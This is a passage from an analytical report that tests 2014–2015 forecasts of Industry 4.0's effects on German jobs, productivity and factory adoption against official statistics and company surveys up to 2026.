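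The September report included a caution, missing from the short versions, that its figures cover only the effect of Industry 4.0 and exclude general market growth and ordinary productivity gains. Testing them against actual employment in 2025 therefore requires an estimate of what employment would have been without Industry 4.0.

### The IAB and BIBB scenarios

*Industrie 4.0 und die Folgen für Arbeitsmarkt und Wirtschaft* (Wolter, Mönnig et al., 2015) compares two projections of the German economy made with the same model. In the baseline, technology advances at its usual pace. In the alternative scenario, factories and farms complete the move to Industry 4.0 by 2025. The German Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) and the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) produced the study with the research company GWS.

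A "lost" job in this comparison is one that exists on the reference path but not in the scenario. A job can be lost in this sense without anyone being dismissed, for example if a company never fills the post.

The model covers 63 industries and 54 occupational fields. It uses an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others, so that if carmakers waste less steel, steelworks sell less and need fewer people. Wages, prices, household spending and foreign trade also respond. Wolter and colleagues added their assumptions in five steps:

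1. Companies invest €33 billion more in equipment between 2016 and 2025 than on the reference path.
2. The state spends €12 billion on fast internet connections over three years.
3. Companies pay for training, advice and twice as many IT services, and by 2025 they need 1.2 percent less material and labour for the same output.
4. Occupations with much routine work shrink and others grow, which raises labour productivity by another 0.9 percent.
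5. Households buy 2 percent more of selected goods by 2025, and foreign customers buy more German machinery and electronics from 2020.

With all five steps, Germany has 60,000 fewer jobs than on the reference path in both 2025 and 2030. Without the extra demand in step five, it has 100,000 fewer.

The €33 billion is far below BCG's €250 billion. Wolter and colleagues tried to count only spending beyond normal replacement.

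The productivity figures have a weaker basis. Wolter and colleagues chose the 1.2 percent so that companies would recover their spending within ten years and earn a return of 9.3 percent, and the 0.9 percent to offset the higher wages of better-qualified staff. Together they add about 2 percent to labour productivity over a decade, on top of normal growth, whereas the Fraunhofer study for Bitkom had forecast 30 percent in machinery. A small change in productivity usually has a small effect on employment, so the small net change in jobs follows partly from the assumptions. Wolter and colleagues also assumed that Industry 4.0 would be profitable, so the model could not have shown that it was unprofitable. They acknowledged that both the productivity gains and the costs could be higher.

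### Counting lost jobs

The number of jobs lost and gained depends on how finely researchers divide the workforce. Wolter and colleagues published three versions for 2025:

- By industry, 200,000 jobs disappear and 140,000 appear.
- By occupation, the figures are 450,000 and 390,000.
- By occupation within each industry, they are 490,000 and 430,000.

The net loss is 60,000 in each count. If a carmaker replaces ten machine operators with ten programmers, the industry count does not change, but the occupational count shows ten jobs lost and ten gained. (For 2030, the study's introduction gives 420,000 jobs lost and almost 360,000 gained.) BCG's 610,000 comes from another way of dividing the workforce, so it does not show that BCG expected more disruption than the institutes did.

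The net figures also cover different parts of the economy. BCG forecast a gain of 350,000 jobs in manufacturing and a few related industries such as mining and electricity. The institutes forecast a loss of 60,000 across the whole economy, combining a loss of about 200,000 in factories and farms with gains elsewhere, mostly in services. For factories alone, the two forecasts are therefore about half a million jobs apart, which is more than the net figures suggest. One reason is that Wolter and colleagues assumed no production would return from abroad, because they had found no sign of it in interviews with companies.

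A year later, the team's *Wirtschaft 4.0 und die Folgen für Arbeitsmarkt und Ökonomie* (Wolter, Mönnig et al., 2016) extended the scenario to services and used new company surveys to check and correct some assumptions. *Arbeitsmarkteffekte der Digitalisierung bis 2035* (Zika, Helmrich et al., 2018) presented the results in more detail. The table compares these results with the earlier forecasts, in thousands of jobs.

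| Forecast | Year | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 23 industries | 2025 | 610 | 960 | +350 |
| IAB and BIBB 2015, digital factories and farms | 2025 | 490 | 430 | −60 |
| IAB and BIBB 2016, whole economy digital | 2020 | 710 | 720 | +10 |
| IAB and BIBB 2016, whole economy digital | 2025 | 1,540 | 1,510 | −30 |
| IAB and BIBB 2016, whole economy digital | 2035 | 1,460 | 1,400 | −60 |

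Including services roughly tripled the numbers of jobs lost and gained but hardly changed the difference between them. The small net loss again depends on assuming that households spend more on new goods and services, the state hires people to deal with cyber threats, and exports rise. Without this extra demand, the net loss in 2035 would be about 280,000 jobs instead of 60,000. Wolter and colleagues wrote that the extra household demand could hardly be estimated. They also assumed that Germany would be five years ahead of other countries, and warned that if it fell behind, it would export less, import more and lose jobs.

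### How the same losses can produce a gain or a loss

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. New machines make 90 of them unnecessary, but it needs 30 specialists to run the machines, so 940 people can now produce what 1,000 did before. (These proportions are close to BCG's.) Two forecasters agree on all of this and disagree only about sales.

The company starts with 1,000 people and would need 940 if its sales stayed the same. One forecaster expects sales to grow by 10 percent, which would require 94 more people and bring the workforce to 1,034, a net gain of 34. The other expects sales to grow by 3 percent, which would require 28 more people and bring the workforce to 968, a net loss of 32. Both forecasters report 90 jobs destroyed. Sales would have to grow by 6.4 percent for the workforce to return to 1,000.

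As with the growth forecasts, industry experts can judge the 90 and the 30 much better than the sales figure. We therefore cannot tell from the best-supported numbers in these models whether the net effect on jobs is positive or negative.

### Estimates of how many jobs machines could do

The most alarming figures came from studies that estimated which occupations could be automated, without modelling sales. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment* in 2013. Together with other researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 American occupations could be automated, then used an algorithm to extend these judgements to about 700 occupations. They estimated that 47 percent of American employees worked in occupations with a more than 70 percent probability of being automated, perhaps within a decade or two.

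In 2015 Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk of the bank ING-DiBa applied the method to Germany and estimated 59 percent. Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn did the same for the labour ministry and estimated 42 percent. The 17-point gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how researchers match American occupations to German ones and which workers they include.

Gregory and Zierahn then joined Melanie Arntz in challenging Frey and Osborne's approach, which treated everyone in an occupation alike. People with the same job title do different work. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the week advising clients. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn therefore used survey answers about the tasks that individual workers performed. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations did tasks that are difficult to automate, which lowered the estimated share of German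 jobs at high risk to 12 percent. IW Consult, a consultancy owned by the employer-funded German Economic Institute, also cited this figure.

The task-based figure is the better estimate of what machines could do, because it uses information about actual work. But both it and the 42 percent figure estimate only what is technically possible. Wolter and colleagues noted that the researchers who followed Frey and Osborne all cautioned that their results could not show how far companies would use the technology. The figures also leave out new jobs. IW Consult argued that the threat vanishes once the positive effects are included, since the institutes' model predicts a net loss of only 0.1 percent of jobs. That argument understates the threat, because the net figure offsets about 1.5 million lost jobs against new ones, and the people who held the lost jobs may not qualify for the new ones.

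The two kinds of figure can come from the same data. IAB researchers measure how much of each occupation consists of routine tasks that a computer could perform. *Digitalisierung in den Bundesländern* (Dengler, Matthes and Wydra-Somaggio, 2018) puts the share of employees affected by this substitution potential at about 15 percent in Berlin and 30 percent in Saarland. The institutes' scenarios use the same kind of measure in step four, but only to decide which occupations shrink relative to others.

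The 2015 study illustrates the difference with an imaginary industry of 10,000 employees, whose work is on average 77 percent routine. Eight thousand of them are in occupations with a routine share of 80 or 90 percent, so a study that counts every occupation above 70 percent as highly automatable would classify 80 percent of the industry's jobs as at risk. Wolter and colleagues moved some of the jobs to less routine occupations and then applied their productivity gain of 1.2 percent, which left 9,880 jobs. The most routine occupation shrank from 5,000 people to 4,418, and the least routine grew from 1,000 to 1,526.

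Researchers also disagreed about who would lose their jobs. Böckler Impuls (2015), a newsletter of the trade unions' research foundation, reported that most researchers considered people with low qualifications most at risk. In the institutes' 2016 scenario, the number of unskilled jobs changed relatively little. Most of the decline was in skilled work that Germans usually learn through an apprenticeship, and demand grew mainly for highly complex work.

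## German output, productivity and employment in official statistics

German manufacturers' real gross value added was about 9 percent higher in 2024 than in 2013, while their employment was almost exactly the same. The Fraunhofer study for Bitkom had forecast that Industry 4.0 alone would add 20 to 30 percent by 2025 in each of the four manufacturing sectors it covered. The smaller actual increase does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong, because the study never stated the baseline for this gain, and value added might have fallen without Industry 4.0. Official statistics can show how far it would have had to fall for the forecast to be right.

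### Manufacturing since 2013

| | 2013 | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value added (2013 = 100) | 100 | 106 | 115 | 114 | 104 | 116 | 109 |
| People employed (million) | 7.44 | 7.51 | 7.72 | 7.77 | 7.57 | 7.48 | 7.44 |
| Real value added per person (2013 = 100) | 100 | 105 | 111 | 109 | 102 | 115 | 109 |
| Real value added per hour (2013 = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 | 110 | 108 | 119 | 113 |

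Output figures up to 2015 come from DBnomics' *National accounts of the Federation, Gross value added, Germany* (2024), a copy of data from Destatis, the federal statistics office. The revised figures since then come from NationStat's *Allemagne Manufacture, valeur ajoutée*, a copy of the World Bank's series. Employment and hours are total value added divided by Destatis's figures for value added per person and per hour. The 2024 employment figure is an estimate that assumes employment fell at the same rate in manufacturing as a whole as in companies with at least 20 staff. Those companies employed 6.25 million people in 2022 and 6.22 million in 2024, according to Destatis (2022) and Destatis (2024). The last figure in the bottom row also assumes that people worked as many hours as in 2022.

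Real manufacturing value added in 2025, the forecast's target year, looks close to its 2024 level. Trading Economics' *GDP from Manufacturing* gives €167.5 billion for the second quarter and €165.9 billion for the third, against a quarterly average of €167.6 billion in 2024. Eulerpool's *Germany Gross Domestic Product (GDP) from Manufacturing* shows it back at €167.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 7 percent below the peak at the end of 2017.

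The forecast looks much better when growth is measured in current prices. Manufacturing's value added rose 40 percent, from €560 billion in 2013 to €781 billion in 2023, but real growth was only 14 percent and the rest was higher prices.

Small differences in these figures mean little because the statisticians keep revising the data. In February 2024, their data showed real growth of 8 percent between 2015 and 2022. The environment agency's *Primary energy consumption in manufacturing industry* (Umweltbundesamt, 2024) showed 4 percent in September 2024, and the current series shows 9 percent.

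### Productivity grew more slowly than before

In 2020 manufacturers cut hours by 6.5 percent but employment by only 2.5 percent. Output per person fell by about 6 percent that year, while output per hour fell by only 2 percent. From 2013 to 2024, output per person rose by 0.8 percent a year and output per hour by 1.1 percent.

The long-run average is much higher, at 2.2 percent annual growth in output per person in manufacturing since 1970, according to Lehmann and Wollmershäuser (2025) in *Strukturwandel*. The Fraunhofer forecast for machinery, chemicals and electrical equipment was also 2.2 percent a year, in addition to any growth that would have happened anyway. Growth in manufacturing as a whole has since been half that rate or less, from all causes combined.

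In December 2026 the consultancy Deloitte reported that German productivity had risen by only about 1 percent a year since 2015, against up to 6 percent in the leading OECD countries. Its press release, *Produktivität in der deutschen Industrie fällt gegenüber Polen, Tschechien und Schweiz stark zurück*, named Poland, the Czech Republic and Switzerland as countries that had pulled ahead. In official data for German manufacturing, output per hour rose at a similar rate, about 0.9 percent a year from 2015 to 2024, while output per person rose by 0.4 percent a year. If the period ends in 2022 instead, the rates are 2.0 and 1.3 percent.

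German productivity growth began slowing decades before Industry 4.0. Niebel (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies in Germany*, divided economic growth since the 1950s into the parts due to hours worked and output per hour. Output per hour contributed four percentage points or more a year to German growth until the 1970s, slightly more than two in the 1980s and 1990s, and about one in the 2000s and 2010s. France, Italy and the United Kingdom had similar declines, so a disappointing German programme cannot be the main reason for the slowdown.

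Niebel also examined the sources of productivity growth. One is capital deepening, an increase in the equipment available per hour worked. In Germany, capital deepening in information and communications technology (ICT) contributed most in the 1990s, when it added half a percentage point a year. In the 2010s its contribution was "remarkably low", even though cloud computing, big data and Industry 4.0 technologies had arrived. The figures show no sign of the industrial revolution that the programme's name refers to, but they cover the whole economy, so a surge of investment in factories may not be visible in them.

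### The baseline that the forecast implies

If a sector was forecast to gain 30 percent from networking but ended the period at its original size, the forecast can still be correct, provided that the sector would have shrunk without networking. It would have had to shrink by 23 percent, to 100/130 of its original size.

The same division works with the actual figures, but Destatis's data on individual industries end in 2022. Lehmann and Wollmershäuser used turnover figures to extend the data to 2024 and calculated each industry's share of Germany's real value added in 1995, 2010 and 2024. Between 2010 and 2024, the share of machinery fell from 2.4 to 2.3 percent, electrical equipment from 1.7 to 1.4, and chemicals from 2.3 to 1.7, while vehicles rose from 3.8 to 5.8. The table below applies these shares to the growth of manufacturing as a whole and assumes that the 2010 shares still held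 in 2013. Because of that assumption and the rounding, the sector estimates could be wrong by five or ten points.

By 2024, eleven of the forecast's twelve years had passed, so the last column divides by forecast gains scaled down to eleven years. A forecast gain of 30 percent, for example, becomes 27 percent.

| Sector | Forecast gain by 2025 | Actual change in real value added, 2013–2024 | Implied change without Industry 4.0 |
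|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 30% | +3% | −19% |
| Electrical equipment | 30% | −12% | −31% |
| Chemicals | 30% | −21% | −38% |
| Vehicles | 20% | +64% | +39% |
| Agriculture (to 2023) | 15% | −3% | −13% |
| All manufacturing | 18% | +9% | −6% |

The forecast for chemicals is very hard to believe. High energy prices may explain why the industry lost a fifth of its output, but the forecast implies that it would have lost nearly two fifths without networked plants. Machinery's implied loss of 19 percent matches the fall in total manufacturing output in 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis. Manufacturers had made up that loss by 2011, but the machinery loss would have had to last. The assumption about 2013 makes little difference to this result. If machinery makers had grown as fast as manufacturing as a whole after that year, their implied loss would still be 14 percent.

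A small gain is hard to detect in official data for a sector as volatile as agriculture. Agricultural output, indexed to 100 in 2015, fell from 116 in 2014 to 86 in 2018, a drop twice as large as the gain forecast for 2025.

ICT, the sixth sector, consists largely of services. The manufacturing industry closest to it, which makes computers, electronics and optical equipment, grew from 3.1 to 3.9 percent of the economy.

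The forecast of 18 percent for all manufacturing is calculated from the study's rule that other sectors would gain at half the average rate. Between 2000 and 2013, manufacturing output grew by 1.4 percent a year. If that trend had continued and the forecast gain had been added to it, output would have been 35 percent higher in 2024 than in 2013, compared with the actual 9 percent.

In 2018, however, this calculation would have shown the forecast exactly on course. The trend and the forecast together implied growth of 15 percent since 2013, and output had grown by 15 percent. Part of that growth was recovery, since output in 2013 was still below its 2011 level. It also seems unlikely that Industry 4.0 had already raised output by 7 percent, as the forecast required, only five years after the associations founded the Platform. Still, the official figures provided no reason to withdraw the forecast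 during the first half of the period it covered.

By 2024, German output was 6 percent below its earlier trend. Other causes must explain that 6 percent shortfall if Industry 4.0 had no effect, or a 19 percent shortfall if it produced the forecast gain.

### Value added kept up better than production

Vehicles are the exception in the table. The forecast for them easily fits the figures, because it allows for growth of 39 percent without any contribution from Industry 4.0. But smart factories in Germany probably had little to do with that success.

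Economists can measure an industry's activity by its value added or by the production index, which mainly tracks the real value of the goods made, but in Germany the two measures have diverged. Lehmann and Wollmershäuser (2024) reported in *Struktureller Wandel im Verarbeitenden Gewerbe* that industrial production was well below its 2015 level in early 2024, while value added had risen noticeably. In *Strukturwandel im Verarbeitenden Gewerbe* (2025), they and Stefan Linz of Destatis traced the gap mainly to companies bundling more services with their goods and moving production abroad while developing and marketing the products in Germany. For example, if a carmaker moves a model from a German plant to a Hungarian one and charges the new plant for the design, the cars no longer count towards the German production index, but the design fee still counts towards German value added.

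Companies also buy fewer inputs per euro of output, which raises value added relative to production. The drug makers' association vfa (2025) considered this the smaller factor and linked it partly to the decline of energy-intensive industries, which buy many inputs.

On this evidence, production indices overstate the decline of German industry. Manufacturing's share of real value added has been roughly stable since 2010, and Lehmann and Wollmershäuser saw no sign of deep deindustrialisation. In July 2026 an industry expert told Christian Herrmann of n-tv that people were deliberately misreading the data. *Lage der Industrie* (2025), by KfW Research at the state development bank, agreed that value added gives the clearer picture but had little doubt that industry was in serious trouble. Real value added also fell from 8 percent above its 2015 level in 2023 to 3 percent above it in 2024, which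 weakens the more optimistic view.

Value added is the right measure for scoring the forecasts because the Fraunhofer study used it. It is also more favourable to the forecasts than production. The gap between the two measures is especially wide in the car industry, and in industries with a wide gap, employment and investment have moved from manufacturing towards research and development. The Fraunhofer study counted new services among the benefits of Industry 4.0, so part of the carmakers' growth may be one of those benefits. But earning fees for designing cars that workers abroad assemble is very different from running the networked German factories that the forecast was about.

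### Jobs: a gain by 2019, none by 2024

BCG first forecast 390,000 additional jobs, then 350,000 between 2015 and 2025. Manufacturing employment rose by 259,000 from 2015 to 2019, so about three quarters of the smaller forecast had apparently come true after four of the ten years. The gain from 2013 to 2019 was 331,000, close to the full 350,000. By 2022 employment was 23,000 below its 2015 level, and by 2024 about 65,000 below.

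These figures are correct, but they don't show whether BCG was right, because its forecast covered only the effect of Industry 4.0. If the forecast was right and its net gain built up evenly, Industry 4.0 had added 315,000 jobs by 2024, and without it employment would have fallen by about 380,000, or 5 percent.

That loss of 5 percent in nine years is far easier to believe than the baselines for output. It would be faster than the official trend, as Destatis's figures imply a fall of only about 4 percent from 1997 to 2013, from 7.71 million to 7.44 million, but the nine years included a pandemic and an energy crisis. BCG gave a decline of 18 percent for 1997 to 2013, and at that rate Germany would have lost twice as many jobs over the nine years. BCG may have meant the effect of automation and offshoring before growth in demand made up for most of it.

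The IAB and BIBB forecast of about 200,000 fewer jobs in factories and farms than in the baseline could also be right. That would require manufacturing employment to have grown by 1 or 2 percent without Industry 4.0, which is also quite possible. The two forecasts are far apart, but the official employment figures cannot rule out either.

### The fall in machinery makers' productivity

Machinery makers were supposed to benefit both from using networked production and from selling the equipment for it. But their labour productivity fell between 2011 and 2015, to below its level before the financial crisis, according to a study by the research institutes ZEW and Fraunhofer ISI for the IMPULS foundation of the machinery association VDMA. Xinhua Silk Road reported the findings, citing the German press.

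The decline was odd because business was good. Companies had full order books, rising profits and record employment. Christian Rammer, one of the authors, said that neither other German industries nor machinery makers in other countries had experienced anything like it. According to ZEW's *Digitalisation Promises Productivity Gains in the Mechanical Engineering Sector*, the researchers tested seven explanations against statistics and company interviews. They confirmed four:

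- Companies had invested in digitalisation that would pay off only later, partly because new business models were just beginning to emerge.
- They had expanded abroad. Profits made at foreign sites do not count towards German productivity, but the German research, design and administration behind those profits count as costs.
- They sold more services, which are harder to automate than production.
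- Official statistics overestimated price increases. When a machine becomes both better and dearer, statisticians have to decide how much of the higher price pays for quality. If they count too much of it as inflation, they underestimate real output.

The researchers rejected the other three, which were reluctance to invest, hiring more people than companies currently needed, and the trend towards wider product ranges and single-item production. Rejecting the last of these slightly favours the programme, because making single items at a profit was one of its central promises and could easily have been expensive. However, according to Xinhua Silk Road, the study also found that the latest digital factory concepts brought machinery makers smaller efficiency gains than other industries.

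The second explanation can be true even though production abroad went together with rising value added at home in the car industry. The effect probably depends on how companies record the income from their foreign plants. A fee that a foreign plant pays to its German parent counts as German output, while a profit that stays in the foreign subsidiary does not.

The decline continued after 2015. Porsche Consulting's *Wertschöpfungskrise im Maschinen- und Anlagenbau* (2019) found that machinery makers' real productivity had fallen by 1.1 percent a year over the previous five years. If Industry 4.0 had added the 2.2 percent a year that Fraunhofer forecast, productivity without it would have had to fall by 3.2 percent a year, even though the industry was not in recession.

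Some companies did much better. The machine-tool maker Trumpf, Porsche Consulting's main example, had raised its productivity by about 3 percent a year and produced €99,000 of value added per employee, over 15 percent more than the industry average. Two of the managers who helped with the Fraunhofer forecast worked there. What those managers expected was realistic for a company like theirs. As a forecast for more than 6,500 German machinery makers, it was far too high. (Porsche Consulting sells advice on productivity, so it had reason to make the contrast a sharp one.)

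Measurement error cannot explain a gap of this size. Statisticians would have to have overestimated machinery price increases by more than three percentage points a year for the reported annual fall of 1.1 percent to have been a rise of 2.2 percent. Across manufacturing, value-added prices have risen by only 1.8 percent a year since 2015. Errors of half a point or a full point are possible, and correcting them would make the decline smaller. The Kiel Institute's article *Productivity in Germany* similarly concludes that the slowdown in the economy as a whole was real, despite severe measurement problems.

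### The productivity J-curve

Of the confirmed explanations, delayed returns is the most important for Industry 4.0 because it implies that low productivity is a sign that companies are investing. Measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its starting point, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees who produce €10 million of value added a year. For two years, ten of them stop building machines to reorganise the factory and retrain their colleagues, and value added drops to €9 million a year. Statisticians do not count the value of the better-organised factory, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent even though the company has not really become less productive. When the ten go back to building machines, the same 100 people produce €11 million a year, and statisticians see a jump in productivity with no apparent cause.

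The economist Robert Solow pointed out in 1987 that computers had not raised measured productivity, and Erik Brynjolfsson later attributed this partly to the delay between introducing a technology and benefiting from it. A 2018 Hannover Messe article applied the argument to Industrie 4.0, and Thomas Lindner, who chaired the IMPULS foundation's board of trustees, expected digitalisation to bring machinery makers gains in the medium and long term.

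The industry experts surveyed for the economics ministry in 2015 expected companies' extra revenue to match their costs after about six years, so companies that invested between 2011 and 2015 should have at least broken even by about 2021. Manufacturing output per hour rose by about 10 percent between 2020 and 2022 but had lost about half of that gain by 2024. Machinery makers' share of the economy was lower in 2024 than in 2010.

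Niebel's figures also weigh slightly against the J-curve. A deep dip requires heavy investment, and ICT capital contributed little to growth in the 2010s. That figure excludes spending on training and reorganisation, so companies could have invested heavily in those instead. But then the dip should appear in total factor productivity, the part of productivity growth that capital and skills do not explain. German total factor productivity grew faster in the 2010s than in the 1990s, and much faster than in France, Italy or the United Kingdom, though some of that growth was recovery from the crash of 2009.

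The engineering academy acatech wrote in *Shaping future value creation* (2024) that productivity growth was "lagging behind expectations" and asked whether the success was just not visible enough yet. The Bavarian business association vbw still wrote of a productivity paradox in *Effekte der Digitalisierung auf die Produktivität in der bayerischen Industrie* (2025), and recommended less regulation as a remedy. The J-curve may yet turn upwards, but the forecasts were for 2025, so later gains would not make them correct.

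### Energy, the pandemic, cars, China and the labour market

The forecasters' other defence is that nobody in 2014 could have allowed for a pandemic or the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The pandemic reduced manufacturing output by 8 percent in 2020, but output had returned to its 2019 level by 2021. The pandemic is therefore not a convincing direct cause of the weak figures for 2024, though it may have done lasting damage that these totals don't show, for example by leading companies to postpone investment.

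Energy prices fit the timing better. Manufacturers' energy use fell by almost 10 percent, from 3,767 petajoules in 2022 to 3,407 in 2023, according to Umweltbundesamt's later edition (2026), while real value added fell by less than 2 percent. Companies must therefore have saved energy or cut back mainly on energy-intensive products, and the sharp fall in the chemical industry's share suggests that such cutbacks account for much of the drop in energy use. But energy prices cannot explain why manufacturing output peaked at the end of 2017, or why machinery makers' productivity was already falling in 2011.

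Value added grew faster in vehicles than in any other large industry up to 2024, which makes weak demand for cars a less promising explanation for the trend in total value added. It may explain more of the trouble among suppliers. Between 2022 and 2024, sales within Germany by manufacturers with at least 20 staff fell by 6 percent in current prices, and many of those sales are of steel, plastics and parts that one manufacturer buys from another.

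The same companies' sales abroad rose by half a percent in euros, which is weak evidence that Chinese competition was not the main cause of the decline after 2022. It is weak because exports might have grown strongly without that competition, prices rose in the meantime, and Chinese companies can also take customers from German ones inside Germany. A slow loss of export markets would fit the stagnation since 2017 better than the energy crisis does, but the official totals do not separate it from weak demand.

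Another explanation, from Elstner, Feld and Schmidt's *The German Productivity Paradox* (2018), is that much of the economy's productivity slowdown came from the five million people who had found jobs since about 2005, mostly in low-productivity work. These workers added to output but lowered average productivity. This explanation fits the economy as a whole better than it fits factories, where employment grew by only about 330,000 between 2013 and 2019 and then fell while productivity stayed weak.

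The energy crisis and lost markets could together plausibly explain why manufacturing fell 6 percent short of its old trend. The Fraunhofer forecast could be right only if they had done three times as much damage, but companies facing a loss of that size would hardly have kept as many people in 2024 as they had in 2013.

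## Company surveys of how far factories have adopted the technology

Productivity figures could be weak either because German factories adopted networked production and gained little from it, or because most of them never got far with adopting it. Output statistics cannot distinguish between these explanations, so consultancies, associations and research institutes have asked companies directly. The adoption rates they found range from 4 to 97 percent, depending on what they counted as adoption.

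### From 22 to 83 percent in five years

PwC's 2014 survey also produced the adoption forecast that is easiest to test. Companies rated how far they had digitalised their value chains. A high rating was given by 20 percent for the links between their own departments and by 24 percent for the links with suppliers and customers, an average of 22 percent. When asked about the situation in five years, 80 and 86 percent expected a high rating, an average of 83 percent. PwC presented these expectations as a forecast that over 80 percent of companies "will have" digitalised their value chains. In the survey's introduction, it went further and predicted that 85 percent of companies would have Industry 4.0 solutions in all important parts of the business.

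A high rating meant a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, but PwC did not publish what a company had to do to earn a 4. It conceded that many highly rated companies had only isolated solutions in parts of the business. In their study for the economics ministry, Wischmann and colleagues complained that PwC gave no details of how it had measured digitalisation, so it was unclear which processes were lagging. They also asked whether the expected rise from 22 to 83 percent was a wish or a realistic estimate, especially in machinery, and thought that only a detailed set of indicators for production could settle this. They still listed the rise as the first result in their summary.

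Only 13 percent of companies with revenue of €500 million to €1 billion rated themselves highly, compared with 31 percent of the largest companies and 27 percent of the smallest. Wischmann and colleagues took this as a sign that small and large companies were more agile. But the middle group included only about 54 companies, so 13 percent is about seven companies. Self-ratings may also not be comparable across company sizes, since a workshop with five linked machines may give itself a 4 more readily than a group with several plants.

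About four fifths of the companies said they were national champions or among the world's top ten in their market, and 37 percent of the respondents were board members or other top executives. These executives know what their company intends to do but are less likely to know how long it takes to get data out of a twenty-year-old press.

### Six stages of a networked factory

acatech's Industrie 4.0 Maturity Index, published in 2017 and updated in 2020, is a better measure. It divides the route to a self-adjusting factory into six stages, each of which requires the one before. *15 Jahre Industrie 4.0* (Fjodorovs and Dieterle, 2026) collects German examples of the upper four stages. The table includes some of these, along with generic examples of the lower two.

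| Stage | What the factory can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computerisation | Run single machines by computer, without exchanging data | A milling machine whose program a worker loads by hand |
| 2. Connectivity | Pass data between machines and business software | Orders that go from the planning software to the machine |
| 3. Visibility | Show what is happening now | Tesa in Hamburg monitors its coating line digitally and catches faults early |
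| 4. Transparency | Work out why it is happening | Bosch in Bamberg uses AI to trace quality problems to their causes across several lines |
| 5. Predictive capacity | Estimate what will happen next | Continental calculates, while making a tyre, how likely it is to end up as scrap |
| 6. Adaptability | Respond without waiting for a person | A press shop in Halle adjusts its presses to each batch of metal |

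The Halle plant, a joint venture of Porsche and the press maker Schuler, comes closest to the original vision. Its software analyses the incoming aluminium or steel and sets the press for that batch from the first stroke, which prevents cracks. It also detects tool wear and schedules maintenance during breaks in production. The owners designed the plant for very small batches, so its engineers did not have to fit the system around old equipment.

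According to acatech, Industry 4.0 begins only at stage three, so a company can be thoroughly computerised without having started on it. The working group's 2013 estimate that IT supported about 90 percent of manufacturing processes describes computerisation, which is stage one.

Examples like these prove that factories can reach the upper stages, but not that many do. Fjodorovs and Dieterle could use only cases with enough public detail to place on the scale. Some companies publish nothing about their advanced factories, and a company's showcase plant may not be typical of its other plants.

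### Where companies stood when the forecast fell due

In 2020, about when PwC's five years ended, acatech reviewed three years of experience with the index. Acatech's partner, the Industrie 4.0 Maturity Center, had surveyed companies. Eighty percent said they had reached connectivity, and 4 percent had reached visibility. Companies that answer such a survey are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the 4 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

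Later surveys had similar results. Fjodorovs and Dieterle cite an average of 2.4 on the six-stage scale, between connectivity and visibility. According to *2024 Industry 4.0 Benchmarking Data*, the survey covered 112 companies in 40 countries, and each answered about 294 questions. It is harder for a company to overrate itself when answering that many specific questions than when giving a single rating. But the sample is small for 40 countries, and the closest available figure for Germany is the European average of 2.34.

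Fjodorovs and Dieterle also cite a 2024 survey by the consultancy BearingPoint, in which companies rated their implementation of Industry 4.0 at 5.2 out of 10 on average. The largest group, 28 percent, chose level 6. This is the nearest equivalent to PwC's self-rating, so it can be used to test the forecast. A 4 out of 5 on PwC's scale corresponds to at least 7 out of 10. Given the average and the 28 percent at level 6, no more than about half of the companies can have chosen 7 or above, even if all the others chose the lowest level. The true share is probably far smaller. PwC had forecast that 83 percent would reach that level five years earlier.

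Self-ratings may understate progress because standards rise. A production manager who was proud of a live dashboard in 2014 might have considered it ordinary by 2024 and given the same factory a lower mark. PwC's forecast could therefore have been more accurate by 2014 standards than these figures suggest. Rising standards are a weaker explanation for the 4 percent at stage three, because acatech's stages describe fixed abilities.

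### An index that rose from 48 to 64

The most encouraging figures come from a yearly index that the consultancy MHP produces with the University of Munich (LMU). The index rose from 48 to 64 out of 100 between 2022 and 2025. Fjodorovs and Dieterle cite this as a clear increase in maturity, but note that Germany remained behind the other countries.

The 64 in *Industrie 4.0 Barometer 2025* (Becker, Delalic and colleagues, 2025) is the average of answers from 823 people in China, the United States, the United Kingdom and a combined region of Germany, Austria and Switzerland. That region supplied 216 of them, so the 64 is not a figure for Germany alone. Nearly a quarter of all respondents worked in information and communications technology, 9 percent each in construction and healthcare, and only 4 percent in the car industry. Thirteen percent worked in a production department.

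In MHP's *Industry 4.0 Barometer 2026* (2026), the German-speaking region scored 52 in 2024, 57 in 2025 and 57 again in 2026, when China reached 72. The average for all regions rose to 66, but that includes India and Mexico, which were new and scored 68 and 67. The original four regions average 65, one point more than the year before. That one-point rise may not be progress, because MHP also added AI to the index in 2026 and the share of respondents from production departments rose to 24 percent. The subtitle of Fraunhofer ISI's *Digitale Revolution oder Evolution?* (2024) refers to the "declining progress" of Industry 4.0, which fits the German-speaking region's flat score better than the rising average.

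MHP's scoring is also generous to companies that have yet to do anything. One question is whether a company can track all its parts and finished products from delivery to customer service. In the German-speaking region in 2026, the answers were:

- no use: 14 percent
- planned: 19 percent
- being tested: 14 percent
- partly in use: 36 percent
- fully in use: 17 percent

MHP calculates a weighted average of such answers, and its published scores are consistent with giving 25 points for a plan, 50 for a test, 75 for partial use and 100 for full use. With these weights, the region's answers give a score of 56, although only 17 percent of respondents reported full use. A country's score could rise by several points in a year in which companies only made plans.

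The data analysis part of the index cannot measure an industry's progress, because MHP asked respondents whether their company was better or worse than its direct competitors. If every company improves at the same rate, the answers should stay the same. The score for automated decisions in production rose from 36 in 2022 to 66 in 2025, which shows only that more respondents thought their company was ahead of its rivals. Becker and colleagues presented this rise as the largest advance in data analysis.

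### From 71 to 97 percent in a year

Bitkom regularly surveys German industry. In its latest survey, Bitkom (2026) questioned 555 industrial companies with at least 100 employees, a sample it describes as representative. Ninety-seven percent used at least one Industry 4.0 application, according to *Industrie 4.0 Goes Mainstream as AI Shows the Manufacturing Way Ahead*, a summary by GTAI, the German government's trade and investment agency.

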